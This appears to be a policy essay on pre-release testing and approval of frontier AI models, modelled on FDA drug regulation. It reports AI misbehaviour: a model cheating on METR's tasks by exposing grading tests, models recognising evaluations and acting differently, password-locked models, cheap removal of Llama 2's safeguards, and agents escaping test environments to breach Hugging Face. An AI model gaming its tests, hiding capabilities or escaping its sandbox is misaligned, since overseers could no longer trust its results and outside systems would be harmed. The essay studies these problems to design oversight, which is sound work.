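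But it isn't clear that enough private evaluators exist. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that there is no independent private market for this work yet and that one will take time to develop. It therefore proposes that the government start the testing and gradually hand it over to private assurers if a healthy market appears. The government would have to approve these assurers and would keep the power to act when they failed. However, the government doesn't have the staff yet either, and it would be competing with METR and Apollo for the same people.

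Officials have a clear advantage where tests involve secrets, because they can use classified information about foreign hackers or weapons, which most private evaluators can't see. Private staff can obtain clearances, but this takes time, and their organisations would have to protect what they learned. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-level access to several rival developers would be an attractive target for spies.

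Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a risk for both government testers and private evaluators. Officials may hope for a job with a company they regulate. Scott Gottlieb, for example, joined Pfizer's board a few months after he stepped down as FDA commissioner in 2019. Private evaluators recruit staff from the same few AI companies they evaluate, and those staff may want to return. Government testers also answer to politicians, who may want to help a national champion or hurt a company they dislike.

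Competition to please clients is the problem specific to licensed private evaluators. Duflo and colleagues point to research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Medical devices are a closer example. In Europe, a manufacturer chooses and pays a licensed private body to certify its higher-risk devices. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of PIP, a French breast implant maker. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV said PIP had deceived it, and PIP did hide the silicone before visits. But TÜV had announced its visits in advance, and Europe has since required unannounced ones.

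Private evaluators could still do the job. Gujarat's auditors were private under both systems and became much more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them. The American bills should copy that change. A regulator could license evaluators, pay them from a levy and assign them to developers, while its own smaller staff ran the classified tests and repeated some of the others. Developers should remain free to invite other evaluators, since a nonprofit that doesn't need the regulator's money can also criticise the regulator.

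The regulator would still have to decide whether to allow a model's release. If a licensed evaluator's approval automatically allowed release, one evaluator that made a mistake or favored the developer could put a dangerous model on sale. If its objection automatically blocked release, a few private employees could stop a product without answering to a court.

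## What the tests cover and how much they can show

An honest evaluator can still clear a dangerous model if its tests look for the wrong danger or don't look hard enough. Asking for "comprehensive" tests doesn't settle much, because tests can be broad or narrow in four separate ways:

1. the kinds of harm they look for
2. the versions of the system they cover, such as the model with and without its safeguards, or with tools like a web browser
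3. the stages at which they take place, such as before the developer's own staff use the model, before release and after later changes
4. the effort that testers put into each one

A regulator needs to see a model tested both with and without its safeguards, because safeguards can mask what the model is able to do. With its standard safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly any of the advanced cyber requests that OpenAI's model for vetted specialists nearly always completed. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user can get, while tests with them off show what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and a guide to running it with the company's coding software.

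Most proposals focus on the weeks before release, but some dangers appear earlier or later. Apollo Research traced the Hugging Face attack to a much earlier point in development, and the reported weakness in Fable 5 came to light after launch. Anthropic's June framework would require a new system card when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or an equally capable model with materially weaker safeguards. The safeguards rule is useful because a developer can quickly make a model more dangerous by switching off a filter. Models used only by the developer's staff get less attention, appearing in a report every six months only if they are substantially riskier than the public ones.

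Effort is the hardest of the four for outsiders to judge. A tester who gets a model to break into a network has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt may mean either that the model is incapable or that the tester gave up too soon.

A regime can therefore be broad in one way and narrow in another. The executive order of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities, but the NSA could use its 30 days and its classified knowledge to test those thoroughly. A developer that tested for thirty kinds of harm with one automated questionnaire each would list more harms in its system card but examine each in less depth.

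### Which harms belong on the list?

The order's list is the shortest, with one item. The American AI Security Act adds chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Amodei would test for four things: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

Longer lists of harms include discrimination, mental health and effects on children. So far, rules about these harms have mostly applied to particular products rather than the underlying models. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent audit of any automated hiring tool they use, comparing how often it selects people of each sex and race. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind users they know are children to take breaks. The California rule does not require any test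 before release.

Anthropic chose its four risks because the harm could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. A lender that discovers its software has unfairly rejected black applicants can at least reopen their cases, but no one can undo an epidemic. A short list also makes it harder for officials to use a vague power over "bias" or "mental health" to punish a chatbot whose politics they dislike. Another reason to keep the list short is that few people can test a frontier model for biological risk, and their time is limited.

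Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By that reasoning, a harm should go on the list once testers know how to measure it.

But this argument doesn't clearly favour the short list, because some of the firmest pass marks currently are for harms that the short lists leave out. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for employment discrimination. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, that is evidence of a problem. The rule is crude, but it sets a numerical threshold. Anthropic's framework doesn't say how large a "significant risk" of catastrophe has to be.

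Researchers can study psychological harm with controlled trials too. In 2025 a team from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks and measured their loneliness and emotional dependence. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, but the team didn't assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more.

The main argument for a longer list is that these harms already affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, but a small change in how a model answers them could matter more than most of the risks on Amodei's list have so far.

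Tests can also miss harms that nobody anticipated. The company that made thalidomide had not tested it for birth defects. Partly for that reason, investigators in drug trials now record everything that goes wrong with a patient, expected or not. Most AI tests, by contrast, check only for harms that somebody has already named.

The two sides may be arguing about different powers, the power to require tests and the power to block a release. A law could require developers to test for a long list of harms and publish the results, but let the government refuse release only for a short list. Customers, courts and existing regulators could use the results for the other harms. A limited release with careful monitoring, like the six-month permissions described earlier, would come closest to the open-ended record of a drug trial.

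### The rule of three

If testers try 300 times to get a model to do something forbidden and it refuses every time, they would naturally conclude that the safeguards work.

Let p be the true chance of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1−p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

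(1−p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well for samples larger than about 30. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
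|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 300 trials without a failure can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in every few hundred attempts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment doesn't cause a suspected harm. It advises readers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

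Current safeguards are often far less reliable than this. Testers tricked Astra into giving some forbidden cyber help, which shows that it sometimes fails. The rule of three becomes important when a developer reports no failures.

### How many patients does a drug need?

In 1994, drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline, ICH E1, for drugs, such as blood pressure pills, that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Under the American text, published in the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a sponsor should normally have given the drug to about 1,500 people before approval. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and at least 100 for a year.

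The figure of 100 comes from the rule of three. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the sponsor can be reasonably sure that no more than 3 percent of patients would have one within a year. That is a weak assurance for a pill that millions might take. The guideline states openly that trials before approval aren't expected to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

The guideline calls for more patients when the benefit is small or uncertain, when only a fraction of patients will benefit, or when similar drugs have caused a particular serious harm. An AI regulator could copy this directly. A model that offers customers little more than last year's model should need stronger evidence of safety than one that helps hospitals repair their networks.

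AI developers can run the large numbers of trials in the table much more easily than drug companies can, because a computer can complete 30,000 automated trials in less time than a hospital needs to recruit 30 patients. However, these trials may not represent real use of the model.

### Three hundred trials or thirty?

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of real use. A drug trial only approximates this. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) notes that people who volunteer for a study may be more health-conscious than other patients, or further along in their disease. AI trials usually fall much further short of the assumption.

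A tester might write 30 harmful requests and have a computer reword each one ten times. If the model nearly always responds the same way to all ten wordings, the 300 trials give only about as much information as 30, and the upper bound is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Running each request a hundred times instead of ten would add thousands of trials but very little information about requests outside the original 30.

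Testers write the requests they can think of, usually in their own language and before anyone has had months to explore the model, so their requests aren't a random sample of what users will type. Criminals also keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through, and anyone who succeeds can tell others which wording worked.

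3/n is probably best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty. A developer that reports no failures in 300 trials can't claim a bound below 1 percent from that evidence, and the real uncertainty may be much larger.

### One model, three readings

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR gives a model software tasks, measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs, and works out the model's "50 percent time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

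GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
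|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because, after discarding the attempts that involved cheating, METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

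There is a case for each rule. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can write the program, so its attempt looks like a failure. But breaking into the grading system is itself a worrying skill, and a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. If a law had required extra safeguards for models above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under either alternative but not under METR's usual rule.

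Although its own measurement had failed, METR judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied instead on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That seems a reasonable use of the available evidence, but it makes the judgement less independent than a reader might expect from the words "external evaluation".

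### Benchmarks with wrong answers

AI researchers found faults in two of their most popular coding tests. The problem is similar to running a blood pressure trial with a third of the gauges broken, which would make the trial worthless.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. Engineers had screened the problems in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82.

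Some tests checked for details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. The best score on the benchmark had recently almost stopped rising, at around 81 percent. If 82 of the 500 problems were close to impossible, a model could hardly have scored more than about 84 percent without cheating, so flaws in the test probably explain much of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

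Some of the test problems and their answers must also have been in the models' training data. Every model OpenAI checked, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents found 200 of the test's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30 percent were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

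Some of the faulty tests rejected good repairs, and others accepted incomplete ones. The best models had scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. If only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, the faulty tasks these models passed must have made up at least a tenth of all the tasks.

OpenAI uses measurements like these coding benchmarks in decisions under its safety framework. If a test rejects good work, a model looks less capable than it is, and a dangerous one could get through. Accepting bad work or leaked answers has the opposite effect and could hold back a harmless model. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the audits even though they made its own earlier advice look bad. Both benchmarks were public, unlike the NSA's, so other people could find the faults.

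### Novices in a laboratory

A benchmark score is like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. Regulators care whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, and a score on a virology quiz only predicts this. Testing it directly requires people to do laboratory work with the model's help.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, without human guidance, on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

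The trial was run much like a drug trial. The researchers registered it in advance, assigned people at random and kept the staff who judged the results from knowing who had used AI, though they couldn't hide this from the participants. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) managed this, so the AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and tended to get further through each task before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

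This result does not prove that AI gives novices no help, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the work was far harder than they expected and few participants succeeded. By the team's own calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

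The trial is still much better evidence than a benchmark. Models had beaten experts on written biology tests, yet novices with those models struggled, partly because they couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The gap between models' test scores and what novices can do with them could close quickly as models improve and people get better at using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

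Regulators couldn't demand a trial like this for every model. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, about as long as the longest review under the American AI Security Act, and the results appeared six months later, when newer models were already on sale. A more practical plan would be to run such trials regularly and use them to check the benchmarks. A benchmark isn't measuring the danger if novices do no better with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one.

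### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in use, but models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

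A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act differently if it does. The evidence on whether noticing changes behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on openly available models in which adding or removing such remarks made little difference to the answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

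A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous skill. It might also behave worse, because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. So a pass shows only how the model behaves in situations it may recognise as tests, and Li and colleagues call the validity of such a result "conditional". More trials of the same kind don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test, and the rate in real use may differ.

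Testers can make their scenarios more like real work, or check the developer's logs to see whether the model behaves the same way with customers. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also try to change its behavior directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

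METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating was obvious and OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### Who sets the pass mark, and when

Developers mostly set their own pass marks. They know their models best, but they lose money when a model fails. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how a company can read an ambiguous threshold in its own favour.

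Evaluators shouldn't set the passing scores alone either. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and expertise in virology gives no one special authority to answer it. Congress could say broadly how much risk is tolerable, as it does when it requires drugs to be safe and effective. The regulator would then turn that standard into specific tests and scores, after taking advice from evaluators and hearing objections from developers and the public. It would need to use something like the break-even calculation above and publish the figures it assumed.

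To set a usable pass mark, a regulator has to specify more than a score. For a safeguard, the regulator might require a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 on a given class of requests. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show this. The regulator would also have to say who writes the requests, how long attackers get, which version of the model they attack and how to count cheating.

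It also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model may not double a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. Hong's trial didn't show that AI doubled it, so a government that had to prove the danger would fail to. But the confidence interval extends to 2.62, so the trial didn't rule out a doubling either, and a developer that had to prove the model's safety would also fail to.

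All this should be settled before testing starts, because people can easily adjust a standard once they know who will fail it. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after the laboratory work had ended. They had a practical reason and did it before they knew which participants had used AI, so the change probably did no harm. An AI developer that tests its own model lacks this safeguard, because it knows whose model it is judging.

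Pass marks can also be set too early. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months before OpenAI gave up on it, so a score written into a statute would soon be useless. It would be better to define the tolerable risk in the statute and the tests in regulations that the agency revises every year. A developer should normally be held to the pass marks in force when its review began, so that officials can't change them to catch a particular company.

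Some tests will fail to give an answer, as METR's did. A drug company whose trial is inconclusive doesn't get approval, so it has a strong reason to design a trial that gives a clear result. If an AI developer may release its model whenever the result is unclear, it gains from an inconclusive test and has little reason to help fix it.

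## Where the comparison with drugs fails

The FDA can insist on clear results because it has spent decades working out how to get them. An AI regulator would start without that experience, and AI models also differ from pills in more basic ways. Critics of an "FDA for AI" often list a few of the differences and leave it there. But a difference matters only if the case for approving drugs in advance depends on it, so it helps to set out that case as premises:

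1. The product can do grave harm, and buyers can't judge the danger for themselves.
2. The product is identifiable, so the firm sells the same thing that it tested.
3. Tests can measure the product's risks before release.
4. The regulator can observe development and testing.
5. Refusing release prevents the harm.

Carpenter and Ezell arrived at a similar list by asking what makes approval regulation workable for drugs. Their conditions are an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that can measure the risks, testing and development the regulator can observe, and an industry small enough to supervise, with doctors and insurers who help enforce the rules. They suspect frontier AI doesn't yet meet these conditions but stress that it could later.

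### Harm that buyers can't judge

People who took Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 wanted a safe medicine and couldn't tell that the solvent was poisonous. The FDA now checks for dangers that patients can't detect themselves. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice, but not to a criminal who wants help breaking into a bank and knows exactly what the product can do. A warning on a pill bottle makes patients more careful, but a warning that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws may just help criminals choose which one to use.

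The reason to intervene against AI misuse is that it harms people other than the buyer. This makes labels and disclosure weaker remedies for AI than for drugs, because well-informed buyers won't necessarily protect bystanders. It also strengthens the case for a power to block a model's release.

Drug regulators have some experience with drugs that harm people who never bought them. In 1996 the FDA approved the antibiotic enrofloxacin for poultry, and farmers gave it to whole flocks in their drinking water. Some bacteria in the birds became resistant, which made infections harder to treat in people who caught them from chicken. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2000, but the manufacturer, Bayer, fought the withdrawal until 2005.

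Sceptics can fairly say that most of the grave harm from AI is still only predicted, whereas Congress passed the 1938 drug law after more than a hundred deaths. Carpenter and Ezell see promise in letting regulators learn from lighter rules first, but they admit that the worst AI harms could be hard to recover from.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Every bottle of an approved drug should contain the same molecule, and the FDA inspects factories to check, but a frontier model can change within days of release. The developer may retrain it or alter its filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Customers may fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples, and someone may connect it to new tools, such as a web browser. Even a new way of phrasing requests can improve its performance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, gives the example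 of "chain of thought", which involves asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering. This made capable models better at many tasks without changing their weights.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reports about a model that has changed three times since launch are much harder to combine.

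Drugs change too, though more slowly. A company that makes a major change to its manufacturing process needs the FDA's approval first. For a moderate change, it notifies the agency and often has to wait 30 days before shipping the drug. It can describe minor changes in an annual report.

For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA has a more suitable tool, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan has three parts:

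1. a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
2. a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks

Once the FDA has authorised a device and a plan for changing it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new review. An early example of a device authorised with such a plan, in February 2020, was software that guides nurses and other non-specialists as they take ultrasound images of the heart.

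A frontier developer's plan could cover new filters, refusal training and bug fixes. It would require each new version to score no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities and no lower on tests of safeguards. Retraining that made the model more capable would need a new review. The plan should also compare each version with the one the regulator approved. If it instead allowed each update to raise the safeguards' failure rate by 5 percent over the previous version, 20 updates could multiply the rate by 1.05<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.7.

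A change control plan works only if the manufacturer can foresee the changes and knows how to test them. The FDA (2026) is still deciding how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and asked for comments on a discussion paper in August. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), many of these devices rely on another company's model, so their makers may know little about how it works. The FDA's paper suggests assessing such a device somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, with broad tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from realistic use. It doesn't commit the FDA to this approach.

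British regulators testing medical AI under supervision concluded that the type of change made to a system doesn't by itself show how much the change matters, according to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*, a press release from a research company. A new sentence in a model's instructions could matter more than a month of retraining. A plan for a frontier model should therefore use test results to decide which changes need review. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes another option, a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

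### Open weights

A change control plan can't bind outsiders who modify a model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusal training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200.

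A regulator would have to test a downloadable model as an attacker could use it, after removing its safeguards, training it further in the dangerous skill being tested, and giving it the best available tools. The same model might pass if it runs only on the developer's servers but fail if it is released for download. The FDA makes a similar distinction when it allows a drug to be sold by prescription but not over the counter.

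A regulator would get only one chance to decide whether a developer can publish a model's weights. The FDA can withdraw a drug, and the remaining pills eventually expire, but people can copy a published model indefinitely, and new tools may make it more dangerous years later. Open weights also have benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Rather than ban all open weights, it makes more sense to refuse publication only when a model crosses a dangerous threshold with its safeguards removed.

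### Side effects, attackers and society

Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage to show how well drug regulators understand their subject. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have spent decades measuring how often the damage occurs and how severe it is. A trial with enough patients gives a usable estimate of the rate. With AI, Carpenter and Ezell write, people can sometimes list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, and sometimes they can't even list the harms.

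How much a test can measure before release depends on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Drug example | AI example | What tests before release can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in ordinary use | Liver damage | Wrong medical advice | How often the fault occurs under test conditions |
| Deliberate misuse | Injecting crushed painkillers | Help with a cyberattack | What the product makes possible, but not how many people will try it |
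| Effects of widespread use | Antibiotic resistance | Loss of entry-level jobs | Very little |

The chance that a model contributes to a cyberattack depends on how many criminals want to use it, what else they could use and whether their targets have patched their software. None of these is a property of the model. Attackers also adapt when safeguards improve, whereas a drug's effect on the liver doesn't change in response to the warnings on its label.

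Drug regulators sometimes face people who work around safeguards. In 2011 the FDA approved a version of the opioid painkiller Opana ER that the manufacturer had designed to be hard to crush and snort. Some people injected it instead, and shared needles helped to spread HIV in a rural county in Indiana. In 2017 the FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug. Laboratory tests had measured how hard the pill was to crush, but not how users would respond to the new design.

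Effects that come from everyone using a product at once are the hardest to measure, even in a controlled trial. Suppose researchers gave a model to half of a town's job seekers, and that half found work sooner. They might have taken jobs from the other half, in which case releasing the model to everyone would not increase employment. Economists found a displacement effect like this in a French experiment with job counselling. A regulator can't reasonably make a developer prove before release that its model won't harm the labour market.

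For misuse, the regulator can learn more from banking than from drug approval. Bank supervisors run stress tests to check whether a bank would survive a given disaster, without estimating how likely that disaster is. An AI regulator could likewise test whether a model lets a novice carry out a serious attack, and demand stronger safeguards if it does. Stress tests still depend on someone imagining a bad enough scenario. Carpenter and Ezell note that tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

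### What the regulator can observe

Drug development is hard to hide, partly because an insurer is unlikely to pay for a drug it has never heard of. AI development is easier to hide. Carpenter and Ezell write that a regulator might know about a lab but miss some of its tests, see the original model but not a modified one, or never learn that the lab exists.

*Certified Safe* grades these problems by difficulty. It classes secretly training a frontier model as "shallow", or fairly easy to prevent, because training takes large data centres and a lot of money. Secretly using a model is "deep", or harder to prevent, because a company could copy the model as soon as training ended and give it to its own engineers to use, or show the regulator one model and sell another.

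Volkswagen did something similar with cars, fitting 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The company misled American regulators until August 2015, when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators the truth. AI researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which perform like weaker models until someone enters the password. Some models may recognise a test without such training.

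A regulator could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it tested, then make unannounced visits to check that the developer was running the same ones. Rewards for whistleblowers would also help. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary draft, suggests that labs may end up monitoring one another. Amazon's report on Fable 5 is an example, though competitors may exaggerate what they find.

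Mandatory testing is manageable while only a few companies can train a frontier model. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that matching the capabilities of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. If that is roughly right, a regulator will have to choose between supervising hundreds of developers and raising its threshold for testing so far that it misses dangerous models.

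### The Hugging Face intrusion

Refusing release prevents only harm that would come after release. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face had occurred "during model evaluation". *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that several models were running with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. A regulator that controlled only sales would never have received an application for it.

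CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour that led to the intrusion emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

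This is a serious objection to control at the point of sale, but the FDA also acts earlier. A sponsor needs its permission before giving a new drug to people, because trials can be dangerous too. In March 2006 six healthy men in London suffered organ failure within a day of receiving an experimental antibody called TGN1412. All six survived. The British regulator had allowed the trial, and the investigators had dosed the men only minutes apart. European guidelines now advise investigators to dose one person first and wait. Unlike Hugging Face, the men in London had agreed to take part.

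For AI, the equivalent of the first human dose is probably the first time a model with dangerous skills could reach systems outside the company. The developer could give the regulator its plan for such a test, including which safeguards would be off, what the model could connect to and who could stop it. Following the lesson of TGN1412, the developer might run one agent before running hundreds.

Drug sponsors must also report serious, unexpected reactions while a trial is running. A similar duty to report every escape from a test environment might have alerted a regulator weeks before the intrusion. But a company can't report signs it has missed, which is another reason to give the regulator access to the logs.

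### Approval at several stages

*Certified Safe* proposes a series of approvals, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft:

1. Before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the developer applies for permission. It predicts what the model will be able to do at set points in training, and describes its safeguards and the security of its data centres.
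2. During training, the developer tests the model at those points. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the regulator can demand more security or pause the training. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on the requirements for release.
3. After training, the developer runs the agreed tests. The regulator repeats a sample of them and decides how the developer may use the model, including inside the company.
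4. After release, the regulator inspects the developer, collects incident reports and can withdraw its approval.

These stages also address the danger of theft. A drug that fails its trials does no harm in storage, but a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights has the whole product.

The scheme might have caught OpenAI's research model, provided the model was large enough, because permission to train doesn't depend on any plan to sell. But the tests during training mainly compare a model's abilities with the predictions, and part of the problem at OpenAI was what the models did with their abilities. Testing the finished model can also cause harm. *Certified Safe* says that developers should run dangerous tests in a protected environment, but OpenAI's agents had broken out of theirs, so the test environment needs approval too.

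Developers run so many experiments that requiring a separate permit for each would severely hamper research. Under FDA rules, once a sponsor has permission to study a drug in people, it can generally begin another trial after sending the agency the protocol and getting an ethics board's approval. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's test facility once and require only notice of each later test that stayed within agreed limits.

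### Years of trials and months of use

Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, objects that models go out of date within months, so a review as slow as a drug's would approve only obsolete ones. He would rather require developers to buy insurance from independent companies that assess their models.

The FDA doesn't need years to approve every product. Flu vaccine makers change the strains almost every year, and the FDA approves the updated vaccine without new trials of whether it prevents flu, because the manufacturer makes it the same way as earlier versions. An AI regulator could likewise concentrate on what is new in a model. *Certified Safe* proposes saving more time by having the regulator and the developer plan the tests during training.

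Compulsory insurance would give an outside insurer a financial reason to examine a company's model closely. It works less well for rare disasters, where the loss may exceed what an insurer can pay. American law has limited the liability of nuclear plant operators since 1957, partly because private insurers wouldn't cover a major accident.

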